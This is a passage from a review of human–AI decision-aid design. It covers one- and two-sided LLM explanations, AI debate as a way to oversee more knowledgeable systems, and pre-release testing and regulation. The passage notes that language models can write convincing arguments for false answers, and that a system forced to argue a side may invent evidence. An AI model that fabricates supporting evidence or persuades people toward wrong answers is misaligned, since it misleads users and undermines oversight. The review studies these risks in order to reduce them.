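In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people who had finished high school to judge whether a language model's answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems were right. The problems came from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, so few participants could work out the answers themselves. Each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

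The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. The other four saw the answer with either the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an explanation that argued for the answer, or an explanation that argued both for and against it.

The paper reports precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) and recall (the share of right answers that people accepted). Because half the answers were right, these two figures determine how many wrong answers people accepted:

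$$\text{share of wrong answers accepted} = \text{recall} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}$$

For one-sided explanations, this is 75.0% × 43.8/56.2, or 58%.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 40.9% |
| Summary of reasoning | 65% | 52% | 43.6% |
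| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 41.9% |

People accepted the fewest wrong answers with two-sided explanations, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. Even if all those judgements were independent, the gap of about 11 points between one-sided and two-sided explanations would have a margin of error of 14 points. The gap between two-sided explanations and the bare answer is smaller. These results make two-sided explanations worth testing, but they don't establish that the type of display affects how many wrong answers people accept.

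The last column shows the paper's own measure, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, which was highest when people saw no explanation. People who saw one-sided explanations accepted more wrong answers than those who saw only the answer, but they also accepted many more right ones, so a smaller share of the answers they accepted were wrong. Palod and colleagues write that one-sided explanations and reasoning traces significantly increased false trust compared with the bare answer, but their own figures show that both reduced it on this measure.

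They also conclude that only two-sided explanations made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But people who saw the full reasoning trace were just as accurate (60.4%) and had about the same sensitivity (*d′* of 0.57 compared with 0.54). The two-sided explanations seem mainly to have made people more reluctant to accept any answer, right or wrong.

Whether that reluctance helps depends on how often the aid is right. Based on these figures, one-sided explanations would lead to more correct judgements than two-sided ones if the aid is right more than about 61% of the time. If it is right 90% of the time, two-sided explanations would be better only if accepting a wrong answer did nearly six times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may well be true of a missed cancer, but probably not of a house valuation.

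Participants rated one-sided explanations as helpful 83% of the time and two-sided ones 72% of the time. Choosing the display by satisfaction ratings would therefore have missed the one where participants accepted the fewest errors.

Si, Goyal and colleagues found the same trade-off in an earlier experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023). People checked factual claims using either a one-sided explanation or a contrastive one, in which the model argued both that the claim was true and that it was false. People with the contrastive explanation did significantly better when the one-sided explanation was wrong, but worse when it was right (73% accuracy, compared with 87%). Contrastive explanations were also not significantly better than just showing people the passages retrieved by a search.

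If an aid is usually right, a 14-point loss in accuracy on the cases it gets right is hard to recover. With an aid that is right 90% of the time, that loss lowers overall accuracy by 12.6 points. The other 10% of cases could add at most 10 points, and only if users went from getting all of them wrong to getting all of them right.

In both experiments, people had to judge the text as it stood. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, instead let 192 people question a language model before deciding. Each person answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Its initial answer was right for three of the four questions. Half of the participants first read an argument for each of the two possible answers.

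Reading both arguments made people less willing to follow the model. On average, they multiplied the odds on the model's answer by 2.9, compared with 5.0 for people who had not read them. In an exploratory analysis, they were also more accurate when the model was wrong. But their overall accuracy improved no more than the other group's, and neither group did better than the model alone, which was right 75% of the time. Their Brier scores were worse (0.376 compared with 0.329, where lower is better), probably because they also became less confident in answers that were right.

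The transcripts suggest that questioning the model helped, which people can't do when they are given only a fixed pair of arguments. Recchia and colleagues examined 72 cases in which someone reached the right answer even though the model's initial answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the person got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or did both. In another 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation.

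### Debate between two AI systems

Debate began as a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than the people who judge them. Two systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Each system is meant to point out what the other has got wrong or left out.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for an answer the researchers assigned. The AI systems could read a text that the judges couldn't see. Judges were more accurate with debate. Selecting for more persuasive arguments widened the gap, raising accuracy in debates and lowering it with the single adviser. Models were already good at arguing for right answers and poor at arguing for wrong ones, so advisers assigned a wrong answer had more room to improve.

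Debate also produced better results than a single assigned adviser in two later experiments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Their accuracy in judging claims rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with a single adviser. Fewer people abandoned a correct belief after a debate than after a session with a single adviser.

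In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life", over three rounds with up to 100 words per turn. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, but changed little with a single adviser, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

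The improvement with debate was statistically significant, but debate's advantage over the single adviser is less certain. The percentages imply that the debate group had 92 people and the adviser group had 80, so the 9-point difference in their final accuracy has a margin of error of 15 points. The debate group also started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve.

A bigger problem for anyone choosing a display is that these experiments compared debate with an unusually weak single adviser. The researchers assigned it the right answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise, so judges learned nothing from which answer it supported. A real aid supports the answer it rates as most likely. If it is right 90% of the time, that choice alone is strong evidence, and a debate hides which answer the aid chose. Recchia and colleagues note that a single adviser that chooses its own answer has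 proved hard to beat reliably.

Debate also seems to require debaters who know more than the judge. In their review of earlier work, Carro and colleagues report that debate does not consistently beat judges who answer directly unless the debaters can see information that the judge can't. Another study they cite found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at identifying right answers. This gives more reason to use debate for questions about a long patient record that the doctor has no time to read than for cases where the doctor has already seen all the information the aid uses.

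Carro and colleagues also tested ways to combine several people's judgements. When people read a debate separately and then voted, group accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Discussing the debate afterwards did not raise accuracy further. Judges were right 61% of the time overall after a debate, but 74% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A builder could therefore send low-confidence judgements to someone else.

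Language models are a poor substitute for people when testing a debate display, because the result can depend on the model. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not quite significant.

### How a second argument can mislead

The main objection to arguing both sides is that it can make a false option look better than it is. Si and colleagues found that when the one-sided explanation was right, participants did worse with contrastive explanations, which argue both sides. They attribute this to language models' ability to write convincing explanations for false claims, which left people choosing between two convincing arguments.

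The loss can be large, as in the example from the section on language models, where experts judged 80% of an aid's arguments for right answers to be strong, and 60% of its arguments for wrong answers. Suppose users see one argument of each kind and judge them independently.

| How the two arguments look | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only the argument for the right answer is strong | 32% |
| Only the argument for the wrong answer is strong | 12% |
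| Both are strong | 48% |
| Neither is strong | 8% |

In 56% of cases the arguments give no reason to prefer either answer. A user who picks the stronger argument, and guesses when the two look equal, will be right 60% of the time. If the aid's own answer is right 90% of the time, replacing it with two equally polished arguments loses most of the aid's advantage over guessing.

The simplest fix is to display the aid's calibrated probability for each answer beside the arguments. If users see that one answer has a 90% chance of being right, for example, they can treat the opposing argument as a list of things to check. But this brings back the anchoring that the two-sided display was meant to reduce. It also doesn't help when the aid assigns a high probability to a wrong answer, which is when users most need the opposing argument.

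Arguing both sides fails when there is nothing accurate to say for the right answer. On question 9 of the house-price experiment, all six features supported "medium", so a system arguing for the right answer, "high", would have had to invent evidence or point out that six features are not many. Pointing this out would have been useful, but only if the builder had allowed it. A system that has to make the best case for its side may invent evidence instead.

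In the debate experiments, one of the two debaters always had the right answer, but in practice the right answer may be missing. If a patient's cough is caused by asthma, a debate over whether ramipril or acid reflux is to blame could be well sourced and fair to both sides, yet still leave out the correct diagnosis.

### Evidence for every option

Showing evidence for every option makes the right one more likely to appear. In the house-price comparison, this reduced over-reliance but did not improve decisions in every respect. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller studied a subtler effect, on how much evidence people require before they say yes.

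They gave 290 people puzzles of 16 words, some deliberately misleading, and asked whether a particular theme was present. A control group had no help. The other groups used an aid that was 70% accurate and had one of four displays: a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, a recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives, or the exploration tools alone. Each person did ten practice puzzles with feedback and ten more without it.

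Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion (*c*) did. Here, *c* measures people's reluctance to say that a theme is present, whatever the aid advises. All three displays with a recommendation lowered it significantly compared with no help, by 0.19 to 0.34. The display without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, which was not significant. Adding exploration tools to a recommendation did not cancel the effect, which suggests that it may be too late to offer people alternatives once they have seen an answer.

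The evidence that a hypothesis-driven display leaves people's criterion for saying yes unchanged is weaker than it first appears. The 95% interval for its effect runs from a drop of about 0.21 to a rise of about 0.03, so the display could have lowered the criterion as much as a plain recommendation did. A lower criterion isn't always worse. The control group was very reluctant to say yes (*c* was about 1.16), and if themes were present half the time, a criterion nearer zero would have been better. Benk and Miller have in mind a forensic analyst, whose false match can put an innocent person under suspicion, but a doctor screening for a treatable cancer might want the lower criterion.

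The effect on time is clearer, as people took 48.5 seconds per puzzle with the hypothesis-driven display and 28.9 seconds with a bare recommendation. Knowing more about such puzzles made people better at finding themes but did not detectably protect them from the shift in criterion. All the participants were members of the public, so the results provide little evidence about professionals.

A builder can also show the aid's probability for every option, which takes less time to read than a full set of evidence. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested this with visual puzzles in which people worked out the missing panel of a pattern. When the aid was wrong, people who saw its probabilities found the right answer 37.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for those who saw a one-sided explanation written by a language model.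 Each group had only 20 people, and the differences between displays were just short of statistical significance.

With logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, the result was the opposite. When the aid was wrong, people reached the right answer in 47.5% of cases with one-sided explanations, 35.0% with probabilities and 27.5% with the bare answer. Overall accuracy was also higher with explanations, at 72.5% compared with 48.5% for the bare answer. The paper gives the same test statistic for recovery from errors and for overall accuracy, so one may be a copying mistake, but the difference in overall accuracy is large.

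This is the strongest result against replacing one-sided explanations everywhere. It plausibly arose because LSAT questions contain everything needed to answer them, so a reader can compare each step of an explanation with the text and notice where it goes wrong. Cohen and colleagues did not test this reason directly, but it fits the maze experiments, in which explanations reduced over-reliance when they were easy to check.

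The evidence is mixed on whether people under time pressure can use more than a bare answer. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 35 emergency clinicians had limited time to decide whether simulated injured children needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. They made more correct decisions with a summary of the patient's information plus a recommendation than with no aid. The summary alone did not significantly improve their decisions, but the difference between the two displays was not significant. Neither display slowed the clinicians down.

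### Holding back the aid's answer

Asking users to answer before they see advice can help them keep a good first idea, but it can also make them stick with a bad one. In their review of earlier work, Mastrianni and colleagues report that users also find systems that do this less useful.

The same review describes two experiments on time pressure. In one, people saw a prediction first and moved away from wrong predictions more when they had longer to think. In the other, people answered first, and those with more time were more willing to change their minds and accept the advice. People in a hurry seem to stick with whichever came first, the prediction or their own answer. A third experiment, on choosing medication, found that people under time pressure decided faster when advice came first, with similar accuracy. None of the three experiments tested experts.

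Delaying the explanation as well as the answer lets a builder see what each contributes. In another of their experiments, Cohen and colleagues had 27 people solve visual puzzles alone, then showed them the aid's answer, then its explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. The answer hardly changed people's confidence, but the explanation raised it without improving their accuracy.

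The aid can also comment on the user's reasoning instead of giving its own answer. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 21 people put together investment portfolios using two versions of an aid. With one, they wrote down their reasoning and the model inserted comments into it. With the other, they received recommendations. The comments led to slightly better portfolios but took more mental effort, while the recommendations gave people more new ideas. Participants were evenly split over which version they preferred. In the ramipril case, an aid that commented on the doctor's note could prompt the doctor to explain why the cough was worse after running, but only if the doctor had mentioned it.

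Clinicians may accept delayed advice more readily if they can compare it with their own assessment. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) follows the development of a tool that predicts cerebral palsy from three-minute videos of babies. Hospital staff saw its prediction only after they had decided on treatment, because the hospital did not want an experimental tool to affect care. The staff trusted the tool once a simple graph let them check its predictions against their own judgement. The study covered nine babies and measured trust, so it cannot show whether the staff would have caught the tool's errors.

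A more drastic design, which Berger and colleagues call a hybrid confirmation tree, never shows anyone the aid's answer as advice. A person and the AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this with existing data by pairing people who had judged the same cases without help, and compared it with ordinary AI advice.

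The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points when the researchers pooled them. But that average gain includes a large loss in accuracy when the AI was wrong.

| | Ordinary advice | Hybrid confirmation tree |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong: final answer is right | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, first person right: final answer is right | 80% | 47% |
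| Overall difference when the AI is right | | 10.4 points better |
| Overall difference when the AI is wrong | | 11.9 points worse |

A tiebreaker has no earlier answer to defend, unlike someone who receives advice. Tiebreakers did badly on the AI's errors because the cases that misled the AI tended to mislead people too. On these figures, the tree gives better results overall if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time, but it protects poorly against misleading evidence.

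It also doesn't catch cases where the first person makes the same mistake as the AI. If the doctor and the aid both wrongly recommend ramipril, the case never reaches a second doctor. Sending the second doctor a random sample of cases where the two agree would at least show how often this happens.

The other drawback is staff time, since between 22% and 49% of cases in the ten datasets needed a tiebreaker. Berger and colleagues suggest giving that role to the most skilled people, who would then see only the disputed cases. The design also depends on people being good at the task without help. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, which unaided people got right only 51% of the time, some displays that combined the AI's answer with an explanation did better than the tree.

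### Letting users contest the evidence

Users who disagree with a display can usually only accept or reject its conclusion. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose letting users challenge individual items, how strongly each counts, and the ranking of the options.

Their proposal uses computational argumentation, which represents reasoning as a network of arguments that support or attack one another. Each argument and each link starts with a weight between 0 and 1. A formula calculates the final strength of every argument from its weight and the strengths of the arguments for and against it. In the paper's simplified medical example, symptoms support or attack diagnoses, which support or attack treatments. Antiviral drugs and antibiotics tie at a strength of 0.40, ahead of a bronchodilator (a drug that opens the airways) at 0.31.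 If a doctor changes the weight of a symptom, the strengths of the treatments change too.

Yin and colleagues allow users to add new evidence and new options, which goes further than the earlier suggestion that users scale the importance of each item. This partly answers the objection that no display can help when all the evidence supports a wrong option. Suppose three independent items support a false diagnosis with likelihood ratios of 4, 3 and 2. Their combined ratio is 24, which gives a probability of 96% at even prior odds. If a doctor knows that the first item is irrelevant and removes it, the other two still give 86%. Adding a missing fact with a ratio of more than 6 against the diagnosis would then bring the probability below 50%.

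The user still has to supply the correction. A doctor could add the diagnosis of asthma and the evidence for it only if they already knew that a cough after exercise points to asthma.

Contesting evidence can also make things worse. A doctor who is convinced that ramipril is to blame could dismiss the bad nights as a coincidence, and the network's output would then match that belief. A builder can keep the original ranking on the screen beside the edited one and ask for a reason for each change, so that a colleague can review it. A strength of 0.40 depends on starting weights that somebody chose, so it is not a 40% probability. Yin and colleagues say it is unclear whether existing formulas keep the ranking stable when the weights change slightly.

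Their position paper reports no tests with users. The first thing to measure would be how often people remove misleading items compared with accurate ones.

### Matching the display to the decision

None of these experiments compared all the displays on the same task, but Reicherts and colleagues describe an experiment by Ma and colleagues that came closer. It compared recommendations, a balanced analysis of each answer, and an aid that challenged whatever the user preferred, and found that each had advantages. The choice therefore depends on the time available, what users know, what they can check, and whether it is worse to accept a wrong answer or to reject a right one. The table gives a starting point for each situation, which the builder should test on the aid's own errors.

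| Situation | Display to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Users have seconds to decide, and the aid is well calibrated and much more accurate than they are | Bare answer with its probability | Users will catch few of its errors |
| Users can quickly check each reason, and the check would expose a wrong answer | One-sided explanation | If the reasons are true but the answer is wrong, checking them makes users surer |
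| Users have a few minutes but can't verify the answer, and accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one | Two-sided explanation with the aid's probability | Users reject more right answers |
| Experts have time for an important decision, and the list of options is short and complete | Evidence for every option | It is slower, and fails if all the evidence favours a false option |
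| There are two plausible answers, and the evidence is in sources too long for the user to read | Debate, with the aid's probability for each answer | Both cases may sound equally good, or the right answer may be missing |
| Users are good at the task alone and have time to form a view | Advice after the user's first answer | Users cling to wrong first answers |
| Users are good at the task alone, and a second skilled person is available | Separate judgements with a tiebreaker | It does worse than ordinary advice when the aid is wrong |
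| Experts often know relevant facts that the aid lacks | Evidence that users can contest and add to | Users may remove accurate evidence they dislike, and the proposal is untested |

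## Deciding whether an aid is fit for use

Before releasing an aid, a builder should check that users do better by considering its advice case by case than they would by always accepting it or always ignoring it. This isn't guaranteed, even if the aid is more accurate than its users.

### Accept, ignore or consider

Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, made this point with simple arithmetic. (The argument is older than the date suggests, since its latest references are from 1988.) In their example, the aid is right 70% of the time and the user, working alone, is right 60% of the time. The user thinks about each piece of advice, can't tell whether it is right, and accepts half of it. Thinking about the advice takes time, so after rejecting it the user is right only 40% of the time. Overall accuracy is then

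$$0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 55\%$$

The user would have done better by ignoring the aid (60%) and better still by always accepting its advice (70%). Without the time penalty, the result is 65%, still worse than always accepting.

If the user accepts 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice, accuracy rises to 66%. That is still lower than the accuracy of the aid alone, although Lehner and colleagues present it as a success. By the same arithmetic, the user would have to accept 78% of the right advice and reject 78% of the wrong advice to match the aid. In their more striking example, the aid is right only 55% of the time, but the user accepts 90% of its right advice and 10% of its wrong advice, and reaches 68%. An aid whose errors are recognisable can therefore be more useful than a more accurate one.

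Misleading evidence makes errors hard to recognise. If the evidence for wrong answers looks as strong as the evidence for right ones, a user who judges the advice by its evidence is back at 55%.

One of their examples partly avoids this problem. The user decides whether to consult the aid before seeing its advice, and correctly predicts 70% of the time whether they would solve the problem alone. The resulting accuracy is 74%, higher than that of either the user or the aid alone. Misleading evidence can't influence the decision to consult the aid, but it can still mislead a user who consults it.

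An aid helps less when it makes the same errors as the user. If the aid is right whenever the user would be, the user can't correct any of its mistakes. In that case, accuracy falls from 66% to 61% with the time penalty included in both figures, barely above the user's accuracy without the aid. Lehner and colleagues report a loss of one percentage point because they start from a misprinted 68% and leave the time penalty out of the second figure.

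These losses depend on how people use advice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that advice can't make people worse off if they weigh it perfectly and allow for its overlap with what they already know. But according to *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026), even an ideal reasoner may make worse decisions with advice, because the advice changes what further information they choose to gather.

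Experiments mostly support Lehner and colleagues. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) pooled 1,955 comparisons and found that people with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), an earlier analysis of 106 experiments found that combinations outperformed the person alone when the person was better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Results varied widely between studies, so these averages can't establish whether a particular aid is fit for use.

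In the dermatology study, CORA's advice raised the physicians' accuracy to 82.6%, but CORA alone was right in 87.5% of the same cases. If the physicians had always accepted its answer, they would have got 36 more cases right overall, but they would have given up all 48 of their own right answers that CORA contradicted, instead of 17. Choosing between these policies requires judging how much each kind of error matters.

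### Weighing corrected answers against overturned ones

With CORA, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and overturned 23 right ones. If correcting an error is worth *B* and overturning a right answer costs *C*,

$$\text{net benefit} = 110B - 23C$$

The aid does net harm if *C* is more than 110/23, or 4.8, times *B*. Because 23 is small, the 95% interval for this break-even ratio is about 3 to 7.5, even if all the decisions are independent.

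If a wrong answer does the same damage however the physician reached it, *C* equals *B* and the aid passes easily. *C* and *B* differ when the corrections and reversals involve different kinds of cases. For instance, the corrections might mostly spare patients an unnecessary cream while the reversals miss melanomas. A wrong answer with citations may also be less likely to be rechecked. People who understand the consequences should set the acceptable ratio before seeing the results.

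Break-even ratios vary between aids. The counts in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a disease of the oesophagus, were 91 corrected and 31 overturned, a ratio of 2.9. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI*, they were 104 and 24, a ratio of 4.3. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports 384 and 46, a ratio of 8.3. But in 33 of the 46 overturned cases, the clinician had started with the same diagnosis as the AI, so contrary advice can't explain the change. Excluding those cases raises the ratio to about 30. The equivalent exclusion for CORA removes six overturned cases and raises its ratio from 4.8 to 6.5.

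An aid that passes on average can fail for a subgroup. When Chanda and colleagues tested CORA with the same language model on open-ended questions from recent case reports, CORA answered 62.2% correctly. Open-ended questions are harder to guess than multiple-choice ones, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier one. Still, an error rate of 38% is realistic for an aid in difficult cases. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the displayed suggestion was wrong in 51 of 140 consultations, or 36%.

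The table shows what would happen at other error rates if the physicians responded to right and wrong advice as they did in the dermatology study.

| Share of advice that is wrong | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Right answers overturned per 1,000 cases | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (as in the study) | 149 | 31 | 4.8 |
| 38% | 106 | 76 | 1.4 |
| 38%, always with a citation that looks supportive | 106 | 134 | 0.8 |
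| 50% | 85 | 97 | 0.9 |

The third row uses the rate at which physicians gave up right answers when they thought a source supported CORA's wrong one (15 of 23). In that subgroup the aid does net harm even if both kinds of error are equally serious. The figure is rough because the study did not establish that the citations caused the reversals, but it shows why a builder should repeat the calculation wherever misleading evidence is likely to be common.

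### What to record before release

Chanda and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of language models in healthcare, over 95% of which used accuracy as their main measure. The calculation above requires more than accuracy. A release file should contain at least the entries below, illustrated here with invented results for an aid that diagnoses coughs.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Rate of misleading evidence by strength | Of 300 false diagnoses tested, 18 had evidence of at least 8 to 1 and six had at least 32 to 1. None reached 100 to 1, so the aid never displays a higher ratio. |
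| Results when the evidence is strong and wrong | In 40 such cases, doctors who were initially right kept their answer 45% of the time. |
| Effect of the exact display on users | Per 1,000 cases, doctors corrected 120 errors and overturned 30 right answers, a break-even ratio of 4. |
| Known blind spots | The tests included no children, and the aid has no field for when the cough gets worse. |
| Conditions for withholding advice | The aid gives no diagnosis if a required symptom is missing or if its searches find nothing on one of the listed causes. |

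The second entry can block a release that the third would allow. The third applies only to the display the builder tested, so a new summary above the same citations needs a new test. User satisfaction can't replace either entry. In *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System*, Solans, Beretta and colleagues (2022) describe a drilling game with more than 400 participants, in which people's behaviour tracked the aid's accuracy more closely than their stated willingness to accept it did.

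Withholding advice when the evidence looks weak works badly against misleading evidence. If CORA had withheld every answer for which the physician found no supporting source, this would have prevented only two of the 17 reversals that followed wrong advice, because the wrong advice in the other 15 had apparent support. It would also have prevented 17 corrections. On these figures, the rule is worthwhile only if a reversal does more than 8.5 times as much harm as a correction does good.

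A better rule would rely on signs of trouble that don't depend on how strong the evidence appears. Lehner and colleagues suggest flagging cases where a lot of data is missing or where small changes to the inputs would change the recommendation. An aid that uses a language model could withhold its answer if the answer changes with the doctor's stated opinion. The builder should test each rule by counting both the corrections it loses and the reversals it prevents. Lehner and colleagues also suggest teaching users how the aid works, and cite a 1987 experiment in which even a rudimentary understanding greatly improved performance.

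### Monitoring after release

To trace a bad outcome to the evidence behind it, the builder needs a record of what the user saw. For each case, the log should keep the user's first and final answers, the exact display, and the versions of the model and source collection. If the log keeps only the aid's answers, the builder can't tell whether a doctor changed their mind.

Whether an outcome is recorded often depends on the decision made. If an aid wrongly reassures a doctor about a mole, the doctor may not order a biopsy, and the error then goes unrecorded. Following up a random sample of patients, whatever the doctor decided, reduces this problem.

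The most useful cases to review are those in which the user changed their answer. In the dermatology study, 23 of the 133 changes between right and wrong answers were from right to wrong. At that rate, reviewers would need to examine about 116 such changes to find 20 overturned right answers, compared with 640 cases picked at random. They should also examine some cases in which the user and the aid agreed from the start, since both may have been wrong.

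Each case needs several reviewers, preferably ones who don't know what the aid advised. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), which studied an aid in working clinics, physicians often disagreed about whether a record contained an error. Their agreement was 0.26 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Switching the aid off at planned times gives a comparison group. *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection* describes an emergency department that switched its aid off on alternate days. The next day, doctors revised 5.7% of diagnoses made with the aid on and 8.6% of those made with it off, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 1,650 examinations with the aid and 1,650 without it, but the study had 262 with it and 405 without. Counting revisions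 also misses any error that the reviewer accepts for the same reasons as the first doctor.

The builder should rerun the tests for misleading evidence whenever the model, search tool or source collection changes. New documents can produce a persuasive wrong answer even if the model is the same. The tests should include new cases as well as old failures, because an aid can make fewer familiar errors while making new ones. The builder should also repeat the test on users if the display changes or if wrong answers come with stronger evidence than before.

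The model behind an aid may change without the builder's knowledge. Chanda and colleagues chose a model that a clinic could run on its own computers, partly so that the clinic could keep using the same version. They say this is impossible with models available only through a provider's online service. An aid built on such a service needs testing on a regular schedule.

### What the FDA and the EU require

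US law excludes some software for clinicians from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published its current guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January (Faruq and Deoras, 2026, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*). The fourth criterion requires that the software be intended to let health professionals independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. Software that doesn't meet all four criteria is a device, which the FDA regulates but does not necessarily forbid.

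The guidance is not binding. The FDA recommends that developers seeking to meet the fourth criterion describe the intended users and patients, the required inputs, how the software works and how they validated it. The output should include relevant facts about the patient and identify missing or unexpected data. The software's recommendations should rest on inputs that "do not omit material information". Software for urgent decisions doesn't meet the criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA also says that some developers may need usability tests.

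A mole-classification aid that uses photographs can't use the exclusion, because software that analyses medical images fails the first criterion. The ramipril aid uses a written history, so it might qualify. Naming a single diagnosis would normally fail the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One FDA example covers a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". An aid with misleading evidence could wrongly rate asthma as highly improbable, so the developer can't use the aid's confidence to show that the exception applies.

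The EU's AI Act applies a different test to systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable the people overseeing such a system to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output), particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions.

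These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Such systems include some used in employment, education and credit assessment. FEDIL reports that the date for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, moved back a year to 2 August 2028.

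### When the evidence under review is misleading

Both sets of rules call for a person to exercise judgement, so the intended use cannot be to always accept the aid's answer. Users must therefore consider each case, which, as Lehner and colleagues showed, works only if they can recognise bad advice. Access to the evidence helps with some errors. Physicians almost always resisted CORA's wrong answers when they found no support for them, but access to the evidence did not help when they thought a source supported the wrong answer.

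In the ramipril case, the doctor could review both passages without discovering that the aid had never searched for asthma. The FDA's advice about omitting material information comes closest to addressing this fault, but the doctor can't tell from the display what the aid left out. The developer has to check for omissions, using the search log and tests on patients with other causes of cough.

Knowing about automation bias doesn't solve the problem either. Chanda and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which flawed suggestions from a language model reduced physicians' accuracy even though the physicians had been trained in AI literacy. A doctor who takes warnings about automation bias seriously may read the citations more carefully, which won't help if the citations are accurate but the recommended option is wrong.

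A usability test should therefore include wrong answers supported by strong evidence, and measure how often doctors reject them. The ramipril aid would pass a test that measured only whether doctors can find and understand the evidence. The test should also let doctors seek information the aid did not supply, if they could do so in practice. A doctor who asks the patient when the cough is worst might discover the asthma.
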